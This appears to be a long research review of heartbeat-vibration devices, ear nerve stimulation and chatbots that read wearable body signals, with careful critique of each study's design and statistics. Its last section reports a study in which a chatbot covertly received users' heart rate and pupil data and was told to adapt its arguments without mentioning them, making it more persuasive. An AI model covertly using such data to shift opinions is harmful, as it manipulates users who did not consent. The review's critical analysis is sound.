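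Azevedo and colleagues tried to remove the belief. They tested doppel, a wristband that produces a double thump like a heartbeat, on 52 people. The experimenter told everyone that the wristband was a new kind of blood pressure monitor and that it might vibrate. It vibrated for everyone at first, but after ten seconds the experimenter switched it off for the 27 people in the control group. Participants then had five minutes to prepare a speech about the use of animals in research, which they expected to give to a small audience. All but one believed they would have to give it.

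For the other 25 people, doppel kept vibrating at about 20% below their resting pulse, within limits of 40 and 65 beats a minute. Their resting pulse averaged roughly 76 and the vibration 58. The rate stayed the same throughout, so the device did not respond to changes in their pulse.

| Measure | doppel on | doppel off |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before (scale of 20 to 80) | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Anxiety after preparing the speech | 38.1 | 47.0 |
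| Rise | 7.9 | 13.9 |

Anxiety rose in both groups, but by six points less in the group that felt the beat. Skin conductance also rose less in that group. Both differences were statistically significant, though the difference in anxiety was only just so (*p* = 0.047). Heart rate rose by a similar amount in both groups.

Azevedo and colleagues favour entrainment as the explanation, because nobody had told participants that the vibration had anything to do with their hearts. The heart rate result does not fit this explanation well, though they note that music also tends to affect skin conductance and breathing more consistently than heart rate. But some participants could well have taken the vibration for their own pulse without any prompting. They felt a heartbeat-like thump on the inside of the wrist, where people feel for a pulse, and thought the device was measuring their blood pressure.

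The control group felt no vibration after the first ten seconds, so distraction could also explain the result. The experimenter knew which group each person was in, and some of the authors worked for the company that makes doppel. The study is reasonable evidence that wearing the vibrating device for five minutes calms people more than wearing a silent one, but Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge that beats at or above the wearer's own heart rate might have calmed people as well.

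### Slow against fast

A 2019 test of BoostMeUp, the app that Costa describes, deals with some of these problems. The 72 participants took maths tests under pressure while a smartwatch vibrated on their wrists, either slower or faster than their hearts. People who felt the slow beat became less anxious, their HRV rose and they did better at the maths. The fast beat had the opposite effects. According to Zhao and colleagues, the experiment was double-blind, and participants were told only that the vibration might or might not match their heart rate.

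Since both groups felt vibration, distraction alone can't explain why they differed. Of the three experiments, BoostMeUp is therefore the most informative about the effect of speed. But it had no group without vibration, so the difference could come from a slow beat that calmed people, a fast beat that upset them, or both. It also can't be used to distinguish between the two main explanations, because participants who were told the beat might be their own may have believed it.

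Other work suggests that the fast beat probably accounts for part of the difference. In *Increasing Heart Rate and Anxiety Level with Vibrotactile and Audio Presentation of Fast Heartbeat*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had eight students do mental arithmetic with and without a vibration of 120 beats a minute. Their heart rate averaged 84 with the vibration and 77 without it, and their anxiety score was 38 with it and 32 without. In a second experiment, with 12 people, a beat 30% faster than the resting pulse also raised heart rate and anxiety, whether people were calm or stressed and whether they felt the beat, heard it or both.

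Both samples were tiny, and neither experiment included a slow vibration for comparison, so the students may simply have found the buzzing annoying while they did sums. Wang and colleagues also cite a cycling experiment by Iodice and colleagues, in which a heartbeat sound that was too fast made the effort feel greater, but one that was too slow made no difference. If arousal is generally easier to raise than to lower, devices meant to calm people would be harder to make work, and an upper limit on the vibration rate would be a sensible precaution.

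### A beat that follows the pulse

EmotionCheck and doppel vibrated at a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues used an Apple Watch that adjusted its rate to the wearer's current pulse, which a chest strap measured:

vibration rate = 0.7 × pulse, but never below 40 or above 65 beats a minute.

| True pulse | 30% below it | Vibration | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 40 | 20% |
| 72 | 50.4 | about 50 | 30% |
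| 90 | 63 | 63 | 30% |
| 110 | 77 | 65 | 41% |

The limits keep the beat from becoming unnaturally slow or so fast that it is arousing. They take effect when the pulse is below about 57 or above about 93 beats per minute.

This loop is odd because it has no target state. Suppose entrainment worked perfectly and a pulse of 90 fell to match the vibration at 63. The watch would then slow to 44, and if the pulse matched that too, the watch would slow to 40, its lower limit. The rule also speeds up the vibration under stress. When a pulse rises from 72 to 90, the vibration rises from 50 to 63, whereas a constant beat would not change. The rule's advantage may be that a vibration that speeds up and slows down with the heart is easier to mistake for a heartbeat. If so, the rule makes more sense under Valins's explanation than under entrainment, the explanation Zhao and colleagues give.

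They tested it on people who drank at hazardous or harmful levels but were not in treatment. They recruited 34 and analysed 26, with 13 in each group, after losing three to interruptions and five to poor heart data. Participants joined by video call from home. They poured themselves one of their usual drinks, imagined sipping it, looked at pictures of wine and then sniffed the glass 12 times. They did all this twice without drinking any, then watched documentary clips with the glass beside the screen.

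Researchers told both groups that the study was about detecting the body's reaction to alcohol. They told the vibration group that gentle taps on the wrist would help the watch collect data, and that the taps might or might not match the wearer's heart rate. The control group felt no vibration and heard nothing about taps. All participants learned the study's true purpose afterwards.

On a ten-step scale, craving rose 2.1 points less in the vibration group during the first round of sniffing and 2.4 points less during the second. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the first is compatible with anything from almost no effect (0.08 points) to more than four points. After the sniffing stopped, craving returned to its starting level in both groups, and the groups no longer differed.

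Anxiety did not change. The alcohol hadn't made people anxious, so the vibration had little anxiety to reduce. The trial therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier findings on anxiety.

The HRV result is harder to interpret. In heavy drinkers, the sight and smell of alcohol tend to raise parasympathetic activity. RMSSD rose 11 milliseconds less in the vibration group in the first round and 8 milliseconds less in the second, though the second difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. Zhao and colleagues count this smaller rise as a success, whereas BoostMeUp counted a larger rise as one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the vibration stabilizes the body's response in either direction. That could be true, but an explanation that fits both a rise and a fall is not convincing without a prediction made in advance.

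The trial also does not show that the slow rhythm caused the reduction in craving. Participants had to imagine a drink, and taps on the wrist may have distracted them. A third group with irregular taps, or taps at the wearer's own heart rate, would have tested this. The trial was small because Zhao and colleagues planned for a very large effect, 1.07 standard deviations, based on the earlier research. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, which would still be useful, a trial of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Small trials that reach significance therefore tend to overestimate the effect.

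### Later tests

Later experiments with slow beats have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a slow vibration changed HRV, a slow sound did not, and neither affected anxiety. They also cite a study by Macdonald and Pollick in which people found a slow heartbeat less calming than other vibrations that imitated natural sensations. But Choi and Ishii found that a vibration of 60 beats a minute lowered heart rate faster than sounds or visual cues did, for example after people had been jumping.

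Keio University's *Smartwatch-Delivered Artificial Heartbeat Stimulation Reduces Anxiety* (2021) offers a reason for the disagreement. A smartwatch vibration that imitated the wearer's heartbeat slowed the heart under stresses such as public speaking, but mainly in people who were good at perceiving their own bodily signals (accurate interoception). This result doesn't fit the simplest version of either explanation. If the beat works by fooling people, it should work least well on those who can feel their real hearts, and if it works by entrainment, how well they perceive their hearts shouldn't much matter. Perhaps people who attend closely to their bodies give more weight to any signal that seems to come from the body.

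*Haptic Biofeedback for Wakeful Rest* (Lee, Filpe and colleagues, 2025) tested a live feedback loop on 20 people lying down with their eyes closed. Each person spent five minutes without vibration and five minutes with it on each of four places: the hand, wrist, forearm and shoulder. Heart rate was significantly lower with vibration than without it at every place except the hand. Alpha waves, which tend to strengthen with relaxation, did not change. The study did not test fast or irregular vibration for comparison.

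The loop may also have hardly changed the beat. Lee and colleagues' formula limits the pulse to between 40 and 65 before subtracting 30%. Anyone with a pulse above 65 would therefore feel a constant 45.5 beats a minute (0.7 × 65), and the average pulse during vibration was 71. The experiment suggests that a slow beat can relax people who are already resting, but it is weak evidence for adjusting the beat to the pulse.

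### Feeding back the true heartbeat

While a false heartbeat may make people feel calmer by misleading them, a true one might help them by making them aware of their state so that they can do something about it. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a study led by Olga Dobrushina in which 30 people felt their true heartbeat as a vibration on the chest and another 30 watched a heart beating on a screen. *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback* (Kim, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vibration improved people's accuracy at perceiving their heartbeat and their confidence in that perception.

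Kim and colleagues then tested whether true feedback changes emotion. They recruited 30 people and analysed data from 26, excluding four because of technical problems. Each person watched three blocks of frightening and funny film clips while wearing a Fitbit. In one block it vibrated with the wearer's own pulse, in another with a recording of someone else's, and in the third not at all. The researchers told participants at the start that the vibration matched their real heartbeat. The recording was a proper sham condition because it felt like true feedback and came with the same explanation.

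On average, the type of feedback made no significant difference to how much the clips changed people's arousal or valence, or to how they described their emotions. Feedback didn't make people better at sensing their own heartbeats either. When they tried to count their heartbeats without touching their pulse, they were off by about 60% with true feedback, 63% with sham feedback and 59% with none.

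Kim and colleagues then looked for subgroups. People who said that they often calm themselves by attending to their bodies seemed to become less aroused by the frightening clips with true feedback than with the sham (*p* = 0.008). Taken alone, this means that a pattern at least as strong would turn up by chance in fewer than one in 100 experiments. But the statistical model tested 21 terms. If none of them had any real effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look this strong is

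1 − (1 − 0.008)²¹ ≈ 16%.

Kim and colleagues used a correction that multiplies the smallest of 21 *p*-values by 21. This gives 0.168, which is well short of significance, so they present the finding as a lead that needs a larger study.

Participants' comments about the vibration were more positive than these results. Ten described it as grounding or supportive and six said it helped them regulate their emotions, while three found it mildly uncomfortable or distracting. Without the sham block and the block with no vibration, readers could easily have mistaken those comments for evidence that the vibration worked.

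The experiment doesn't refute the earlier ones, because it wasn't designed to produce a slow beat. The recording could be faster or slower than the wearer's pulse, and a frightened viewer's true heartbeat is not slow either. But the result does count somewhat against distraction as an explanation, since two kinds of vibration did no better on average than none. The studies of slow beats still lack a comparison vibration that feels the same and comes with the same explanation but differs in speed. BoostMeUp came closest, with its fast beat. An ideal trial would add a beat at the wearer's own rate and a group with no vibration. Researchers would tell half of each vibration group that the beat is their own heartbeat and the other half that it isn't.

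That last comparison matters for products because most of these experiments hid the purpose of the vibration to keep people's expectations from affecting the results, but a company can't easily sell a calming wristband without saying what it is for. A later section on consent covers whether it should be allowed to. Buyers who expect to feel calmer may benefit more than the people in the experiments did, or less if the effect depends on mistaking the beat for one's own heart. *The CalmingMoments Recruiting for Participants*, a recruitment page for a one-week field study, tells volunteers that the vibration is meant to help with anxiety. They will feel it at random times during the day, which is much closer to ordinary use than five minutes in a laboratory.

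### Stimulating the vagus nerve through the ear

In principle, electrical stimulation doesn't depend on what people think a signal means. A branch of the vagus nerve runs close to the skin in the hollow just above the ear canal. A device placed there sends a weak current through the skin, and the nerve carries the signal to the brainstem. From there it can reach areas that govern alertness and the stress response. The brainstem also controls the vagal fibres that slow the heart, so stimulation could in theory lower heart rate and raise HRV.

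*Scientists develop device to reduce stress* (Kim, *Newsweek*, November 2026) describes SONA, an ear device that adds a feedback loop to nerve stimulation. SONA measures HRV and breathing, stimulates the nerve, measures again and adjusts the stimulation, both during a session and from one session to the next. Sessions last 10 to 20 minutes and include soundscapes. The stimulation takes no effort, but the user also follows a guide for slow breathing.

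Jane Ollis, SONA's founder, acknowledges that ear stimulation had inconsistent effects on HRV in earlier studies. She thinks this is because most of those studies gave everyone the same dose. She says that in her team's early studies of healthy volunteers, stimulation shifted HRV towards rest in every participant and strengthened a brain-wave pattern linked to lower stress. People with tinnitus, chronic pain and Parkinson's disease also reported that their symptoms improved. These are the maker's claims about small early studies, and the sham-controlled trials are still to come.

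The trials Ollis cites as support did not test SONA's loop. In one, from 2024, people with chronic insomnia improved their sleep scores twice as much with ear stimulation as with a sham, which is good evidence that stimulation can help with insomnia. In another, people with chronic migraine had 7.0 fewer headache days a month with stimulation at 1 pulse a second and 3.3 fewer at 25 pulses a second. Ollis argues from this that the dose should suit the person. But everyone in the better group got the same 1 pulse a second, so the result is at least as good an argument for finding one setting that works and giving it to everyone.

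Doctors whom Kim interviewed for *Newsweek* found the idea plausible but unproven. The psychiatrist Mintimer Missarov knew of no evidence that adaptive stimulation improves sleep more than the same device on a fixed setting. He also pointed out that slow breathing raises HRV within minutes, so the breathing guide may be the main cause when a user's HRV jumps during a session. Hanul Bhandari, a neurologist and sleep specialist, added that HRV is only an indirect sign of vagus nerve activity.

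The breathing guide could bias the software as well as mislead the user. Suppose the stimulation has no effect, and slow breathing gradually raises someone's RMSSD from 30 to 45 milliseconds over ten minutes. If a device applies a weak current for the first five minutes and a stronger one for the next five, RMSSD will be higher with the stronger current. A simple learning rule would then select strong stimulation for this person, and might keep increasing it from session to session. Because SONA also measures breathing, its software could correct for this, but only if it can estimate how much the breathing would have raised RMSSD without the current.

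Trials could separate these effects in two steps. To test the stimulation, researchers could give everyone the breathing guide, then send the current to the usual place for half of them and to the earlobe, which the vagus nerve doesn't supply, for the rest. To test the loop, they could let some users' own HRV and breathing control the current and give the others a replay of someone else's session. Both groups would receive the same amount of stimulation with the same changes in strength, but those changes would depend on the user's own body only in the first group. If both groups did equally well, adjusting the current to the user's own signals would have no added benefit.

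## Chatbots that read the user's body

A chatbot can respond to a racing heart by softening its tone, asking what happened, suggesting an exercise or pressing an argument, whereas a vibrating wristband can change little besides its rhythm and a nerve stimulator little besides its current. Several research groups have given chatbots access to users' body signals, mostly hoping to support people under stress, but there is little evidence so far that the signals make a chatbot better at calming anyone. The most striking result comes from *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which people argued with a chatbot that secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. They rated it as more persuasive than a version without the data.

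### How body data reach a language model

Most language models take in text, so a developer who wants one to use body signals usually has to convert the signals to text first. The software adds this text to the prompt, the input the model uses to write a reply. Users see their own messages and the chatbot's answers, but normally not the rest of the prompt.

The text can take three forms. If a pulse sensor takes 200 readings a second, 30 seconds of data might reach the model in any of these ways (the examples are invented):

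| Form | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Raw readings | 6,000 numbers from the light sensor |
| Features | "Heart rate 88, resting heart rate 72" |
| Written summary | "The user seems more tense than usual" |

Raw readings keep all the information, but they fill up the prompt, and language models handle long lists of numbers poorly. Features are compact, but the model still has to interpret them for the individual user. A summary is the easiest to use, but it contains an interpretation that may be wrong. A heart rate of 88 could come from climbing stairs, and the word "tense" alone gives the chatbot no indication of that.

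The prompt also needs an instruction to use the data. Without one, a model may ignore the data, as a test by Wei and colleagues (described below) shows.

Body signals can also trigger a conversation, much as EarStreAM's threshold rule starts a meditation. The prototype *EmBot* sends a notification when a wearable detects stress, then opens a chat with a language model. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), several experts who tried EmBot wanted it to explain which signal had prompted the chat, such as a rise in heart rate, and to take location, activity and sleep into account. An explanation would make a false alarm easier to correct, because a user who had just run for a bus could say so.

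False alarms are likely to be common. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MEM-STRESS*, cite an earlier study in which only a fraction of the stress events that a wearable flagged were worth a chatbot conversation. Their own system avoids this problem by starting conversations on a schedule and using body data only to shape them.

### The three memory layers of MEM-STRESS

MEM-STRESS is a chatbot for people with everyday stress. Users wear an Oura smart ring and talk to the chatbot every other day. It runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and suggests exercises from dialectical behavior therapy, which teaches skills for tolerating distress and managing emotions. Its memory has three layers:

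1. Episodic memory stores what the ring recorded, about 160 measurements a day on sleep, heart activity, movement, breathing and recovery. The chatbot never reads this layer directly.
2. Pattern memory compares the day before the conversation with the average of all the user's earlier days. For each measurement, a fixed rule writes a sentence giving the direction and size of the change. It labels changes of less than 5% "stable".
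3. Semantic memory holds two texts that the language model writes before each conversation. One summarizes earlier conversations, and the other cautiously interprets the user's recent state.

Suppose a user's resting heart rate averages 60 beats a minute and their HRV averages 50 milliseconds, but yesterday's readings were 66 and 40. Pattern memory records a 10% rise in heart rate and a 20% fall in HRV. Semantic memory might link these changes to a short night's sleep and an argument the user mentioned last time. The chatbot could then open by saying that the user's body seems to have recovered less than usual and asking what has been going on.

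The software also picks the eight pattern statements that best match what the user just wrote and their mood rating. It pairs each with a hint, such as "Offer a body-calming step because cardiovascular or breathing patterns may reflect activation". The prompt instructs the model to choose exercises based mainly on pattern memory, but to give priority to the user's own account if the two conflict.

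The 5% rule is crude because it applies the same threshold to every measurement. Most people's step counts differ by far more than 5% from day to day, while their breathing rate during sleep usually varies much less. With 160 measurements, some will cross that threshold on almost any day, so the chatbot will nearly always have a bodily change to mention, even if nothing is wrong. A rule based on how much each measurement normally varies for the user would flag fewer ordinary days.

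This feedback loop is also very slow. Daily figures can show a week of poor sleep, but not that someone is becoming agitated during the conversation or calming down after an exercise.

### Four weeks with and without body data

Shimgekar and colleagues tested MEM-STRESS on 60 adults from a university community. Half used MEM-STRESS, and the other half used a control chatbot that had the same language model and exercises and remembered earlier conversations, but had no body data. The study lasted four weeks, with 13 scheduled conversations. Participants filled in the Perceived Stress Scale, which runs from 0 to 40, at the start and after every fourth conversation.

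| | MEM-STRESS | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived stress at the start | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| Perceived stress after 12 conversations | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Fall | 14.2% | 3.6% |

The fall in stress within the MEM-STRESS group was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups was not. Over 12 conversations, stress fell an estimated 2.3 points more with MEM-STRESS. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 points in favour of MEM-STRESS to 0.1 points against it, so the data fit anything from a useful benefit to none. With 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.74 standard deviations or more.

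The groups were not randomized either. Which group people joined depended partly on which of two flyers they answered, and the MEM-STRESS flyer may have attracted different kinds of people because it invited them to try a smart ring. The control group had no rings, so a benefit could also come from wearing a ring and looking at its app rather than from the chatbot's use of the data.

The MEM-STRESS group also started with slightly more stress, and unusually high scores tend to fall when people answer the same questions again. The decline was clearest among women and people with master's degrees, two subgroups in which the MEM-STRESS users had started with significantly more stress than the controls. A larger trial would deal with all these problems by giving everyone a ring and randomly choosing whose data reached the chatbot.

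The arousal ratings measure calming more directly. Before and after each conversation, participants rated themselves on a nine-point scale from calm to tense. At the start of the study, this rating fell over a conversation by an estimated 0.6 points with the control chatbot and 0.5 points with MEM-STRESS, which was not a significant difference. Talking to either chatbot may have helped, or participants may have calmed down because the stressful memory they had just been asked to recall was fading. In either case, there was no sign that body data made the conversations more calming.

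The ring recorded an average heart rate of 76 beats per minute during conversations, compared with about 81 in the hour before and 80 in the hour after. But people usually sit still while they type, and Shimgekar and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the chatbot.

Body data changed what the chatbot talked about. It mentioned the user's activity in 72% of sessions, sleep in 68% and heart rate in 45%. It also recommended more exercises that work through the body. One of these, TIPP, combines cold, intense exercise, paced breathing and muscle relaxation. It came up in 14.5% of MEM-STRESS sessions and 5.7% of control sessions. After another exercise, which involves pausing and observing before acting, a participant wrote, "I felt my heartbeat slow down".

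Mentioning someone's sleep can evidently make a chatbot's advice feel more personal without improving it. In the final questionnaire, 44.4% of MEM-STRESS users praised the chatbot's personalization, compared with 14.3% of control users. But the two groups rated its recommendations about equally, and most people in both found its suggestions generic or repetitive.

### Where MEM-STRESS misfired

Among MEM-STRESS users, 48.1% reported problems with the sensor or tracking. Some were recording errors, such as when the ring logged one person's runs as swimming and got the length of another's bicycle commute wrong.

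Other errors arose after the recording. One participant complained that the chatbot had called their sleep bad after nights when they had slept well and the ring had given them a high score. Comparing sleep with a personal average could cause this mistake. If someone usually sleeps eight hours, a good night of seven and a half is 6% below average. Pattern memory records a decrease, which the language model might then describe as poor sleep.

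The chatbot sometimes misinterpreted accurate data. When one participant felt bad about a few unproductive days, it said that high activity and low recovery suggested strain, and that it made sense that "your mindset feels more fragile right now". The participant explained that the energy had gone into travelling with a partner. In other sessions, the chatbot brought up body signals even though the user had reported little stress.

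A wrong remark of this kind could annoy someone and might also make them feel stressed, as a high stress score on a watch might. Shimgekar and colleagues did not test whether such remarks cause stress.

One of the researchers read one full conversation from each of 15 MEM-STRESS users and found that the data supported every statement about the body. This is only modest evidence that errors are rare, because if 5% of conversations contained an unsupported statement, a random sample of 15 would still include none of them about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

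The prompts may have contributed to the misfires. They instructed the model to look first at changes since the last conversation, but the field for these changes was empty in every file the researchers inspected. The model therefore had to compare single days with the long-term average. One user found these comparisons too obvious and wanted to hear about links across days, such as a walk followed by better sleep. The interpretation prompt included a request for caution, but also the line "Longer and more detailed is better." A model that has to write at length about ordinary variation will probably treat some of it as meaningful.

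Shimgekar and colleagues recommend that a chatbot ask users about their body data rather than state a conclusion. If the chatbot had asked, "You moved more than usual yesterday. Was that a good thing?", the traveller could have explained before it mentioned strain.

### A digital human that mirrored emotions

Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, built a system that responded within seconds. An animated woman on a screen talked with 23 people about emotional pictures while sensors recorded their EEG, skin conductance and pulse. The software chose from scripted replies and did not use a language model. Every five seconds, it used the last 20 seconds of data to classify the person's arousal as high or low and their mood as pleasant or unpleasant. The woman's face then mirrored the detected emotion, and her next reply depended on the emotion detected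 most often while the person was speaking.

The software combined the three signals by a vote. For arousal, each signal counted as +1 (high) or −1 (low), and the total was

EEG + 2 × skin conductance + 2 × pulse.

The EEG determined the result only when skin conductance and pulse disagreed. Skin conductance counted twice because earlier studies had found it reliable for arousal, but in this experiment it matched people's own reports least often, at 58%, compared with 65% for each of the other two. The combined vote matched reported arousal 69.1% of the time and reported valence 57.3% of the time.

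The facial expression depended on both estimates. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been right about 40% of the time (0.691 × 0.573). A random pick from the four combinations would be right 25% of the time.

Each participant also talked with a neutral version of the same woman, and they rated the mirroring version as more empathetic. Their skin conductance had larger peaks with the mirroring version, which suggests higher arousal, but their HRV was also higher, which designers usually read as lower stress. Saffaryazdi and colleagues suggest that people were both more engaged and better at regulating their emotions. Another possible explanation is that people spoke differently to the two versions, since talking changes breathing and breathing changes HRV. Some participants also said that empathy from a machine felt weird or made them nervous, and skin conductance would rise with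 nervousness as well as with enjoyment.

The experiment doesn't show that the sensors caused any of this. The neutral woman gave neutral replies and showed no expression while people spoke, so almost any expressive face might have seemed more empathetic. A better control would have been an equally expressive woman whose face followed someone else's recorded signals.

Mirroring is also a questionable way to calm people. When the software detected unpleasant high arousal, the woman's face showed anger or fear, although she replied compassionately. Seeing a frightened face might make an anxious person more anxious, creating positive feedback. People found her less empathetic in unpleasant conversations, and Saffaryazdi and colleagues suggest that a neutral or concerned expression might work better in them.

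### What UbiMyTherapist has shown so far

*Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, June 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a system from the University of Ottawa, as detecting distress before the user asks for help. The system's published evaluation is much more limited than this description suggests.

*Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026), the doctoral thesis behind the system, explains how the system is meant to work. When a user sends a message, a coordinating program collects passages from a textbook on cognitive behavioral therapy, a summary of the user's personal and medical history, and a summary of their recent emotional states, such as "elevated stress on most of the past seven days". Software estimates those states from the pulse signal of a smartwatch. The program then combines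 these texts with the user's message in one prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

Al Ghoul had 24 people compare this full version with three simpler ones: GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with more careful instructions, and GPT-4o with the textbook. The full version did best on empathy, personalization and resemblance to a therapist.

But the chatbot never received data from a participant's body. Participants played one of three fictional people: a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend, or a person with borderline personality disorder. Al Ghoul invented a 30-day emotional record to suit each character. The full version also had the character's case description, so it could have seemed more personal just because it had more information about the character. The chatbot never started a conversation, so the study did not test whether it could detect distress before someone asked for help.

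The study's emotional context was neither real-time nor measured. At most, the study suggests that a chatbot seems more attentive when its prompt contains a plausible history. It can't support Al Ghoul's claim, quoted in the University of Ottawa's announcement *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, that the results confirmed that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference". According to the announcement, the team still plans to add live interventions triggered by a smartwatch.

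### Persuasion based on body signals

The idea of tailoring persuasion to body signals predates these chatbots. Wei and colleagues cite *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive technology*, a 2022 article by Spelt and colleagues, among work on how such adaptation can benefit users, for instance when a coaching program responds to stress or fatigue. The article takes a user-modelling approach, in which a program builds a profile of each person and adapts to it. A language model can turn a few readings into a tailored argument without first building such a profile, though it may misread them.

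The purpose can also differ. People who sign up for coaching usually want the change the program encourages, but Wei and colleagues studied a chatbot whose task was to argue against its users' beliefs, using data the users didn't know it had.

The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset with a built-in pulse sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each participant chose four statements they had a clear opinion about, on subjects such as education, social media and the cost of living. They then discussed each statement aloud for six to eight minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot took the opposite side and argued in at most two sentences at a time.

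The chatbot received body data in two of the four conversations. The headset looked and felt the same in all of them.

| Conversations | What participants knew | What the chatbot received |
|---|---|---|
| First and second, in varying order | Nothing about the sensing | Body data in one, none in the other |
| Third and fourth, in varying order | That it could read their heart rate and pupils | Body data in one, none in the other |

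When sensing was on, the model received data after each of the participant's replies. The data were the standard deviations of heart rate and of each pupil's diameter, measured from the appearance of the chatbot's message to the end of the reply, along with resting averages. The prompt included instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt the argument without mentioning the signals. When sensing was off, the model received neither the data nor these instructions.

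A standard deviation shows how much a signal varied but not in which direction. Heart rates of 70, 70, 80 and 80 have the same standard deviation, 5, as heart rates of 80, 80, 70 and 70. The model could therefore detect that someone's heart rate had changed during an argument, but not whether it had gone up or down. Speaking can also change heart rate, and a flashing red light that warned participants about the 50-second time limit might have affected their pupils. Wei and colleagues treat the data as ambiguous and do not claim that the chatbot recognized emotions accurately.

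### How much more persuasive it was

Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had body data and 2.33 when it did not. The difference was 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17), or 1.34 after adjusting for which version people used first. This is a large difference, though even the version with body data scored slightly below the middle of the scale.

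Participants also rated their agreement with each statement before and after the conversation. Wei and colleagues left out three conversations in which people had started out neutral. They counted the other 93, from before and after disclosure together:

| Change in opinion | Sensing on (47) | Sensing off (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the chatbot's position | 25 (53%) | 12 (26%) |
| None | 16 | 28 |
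| Away from the chatbot's position | 6 | 6 |

Opinions were about twice as likely to move toward the chatbot's view when sensing was on. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 3.20, but this compares the odds of movement (25 to 22 with sensing on, 12 to 34 with it off), so it doesn't mean that movement was three times as likely. On average, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's view with sensing on, but the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be close to zero.

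A change of one point on a seven-point scale counted as movement. People who start with a strong opinion have more room to move toward the middle than away from it, so some of this movement would probably have happened without any persuasion. This effect should apply to both versions and does not explain the difference between them. Participants gave their second rating straight after each conversation, and Wei and colleagues did not check whether the changes lasted.

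Sensing didn't significantly change how aroused people said they felt, or how pleasant their feelings were. They reported slightly more negative feelings with sensing on, but the result was borderline (*p* = 0.050). If the chatbot did become more persuasive, it apparently did so without making people noticeably more agitated or relaxed. It used signs of arousal to choose words meant to change people's opinions.

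### Whether the body data did the persuading

The version with sensing had both body data and extra instructions, so either could have made it more persuasive. Wei and colleagues had run a smaller test beforehand that helps to separate the two. They collected 63 remarks that five people had made while their heart rate was raised, and had the model reply to each remark under four conditions. Four researchers judged whether each reply had adapted to the speaker's emotion, without knowing which condition it came from, giving 252 judgments for each condition.

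| What the model received | Replies judged to adapt | Tested for persuasion in the main study |
|---|---|---|
| Data and instruction | 99.6% | Yes |
| Instruction only | 15.1% | No |
| Data only | 2.8% | No |
| Neither | 7.1% | Yes |

Sensor data without an instruction had no visible benefit, and the rate was slightly lower than with neither. The instruction without data had a small effect. The model adapted reliably only when it had both, which is some evidence against the simplest objection, that the instruction alone would have had the same effect.

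However, the judges were looking for adaptation to emotion, and a reply can be persuasive without it. An instruction to infer someone's state and choose a tone might make a chatbot more assertive in a way the judges did not count. The main study's conversation logs make this plausible. With sensing on, an average of 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and conversations were slightly shorter. Perhaps a chatbot that made statements impressed people more than one that kept asking questions. If so, a developer could get the same result without a sensor by telling a chatbot to ask fewer questions.

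The test also doesn't show that the model's responses depended on the data being correct. All the remarks came from moments when heart rate was raised, so it is unclear whether the model would have responded differently to a calm person. A model told to find an emotion in a set of numbers may report one whatever the numbers are.

Two more conditions in the main study would have answered most of these questions. In one, the chatbot would get the instruction but no data. In the other, it would get the instruction and another person's data, like the recorded heartbeats used as a sham in the vibration study described earlier. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with another person's data, its persuasiveness would not depend on reading the user's body, and the prompt would explain the effect.

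Research on tailored persuasion gives another reason to run this comparison. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic facts about its opponent, but they also cite large studies in which tailoring a message to the recipient added little to a strong general argument. If knowing someone's background adds little, it would be surprising if tracking changes in their pulse helped much.

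### What changed after disclosure

After the second conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. The advantage from sensing then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer significant. The average rating across both versions of the chatbot fell from about 3.0 to about 2.0. One explanation is that people judge a persuader more harshly once they know its tactics.

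But disclosure always came at the midpoint, because people can't go back to not knowing. Anything else that differed between the first and second halves could have contributed, such as the topics or the novelty of arguing in virtual reality. Wei and colleagues checked for a gradual decline but found a sudden drop of about 1.6 points at the midpoint, so growing boredom is not a good explanation, though four conversations are too few to say much about a trend. A cleaner design would tell a random half of the participants about the sensing at the start and the other half only at the end.

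Wei and colleagues found that, unlike ratings, the shift in people's opinions toward the chatbot's did not change significantly after disclosure. Neither did the amount that sensing added to that shift. If this is right, a warning could make people think less of a chatbot's arguments without making people harder to persuade. The study was too small to establish that, since with 93 conversations it could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

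The disclosure was also incomplete. Participants knew that the chatbot could read their bodies, but not that it did so in only one of the two remaining conversations, or how the data affected what it said. One participant knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Wei and colleagues propose a visible indicator and a real option to turn the adaptation off, both discussed in a later section on consent and transparency.

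The small sample matters less for the ratings than it would in a study with separate groups, because each person tried both versions. But as with the small vibration trials, the measured 1.42-point advantage is probably an overestimate. The participants all came through university channels, most spoke Mandarin with the chatbot, and each rated its persuasiveness with a single question. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. A newer model might use body signals better, or it might argue so well without them that they add nothing.

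## When changing someone's arousal is manipulation

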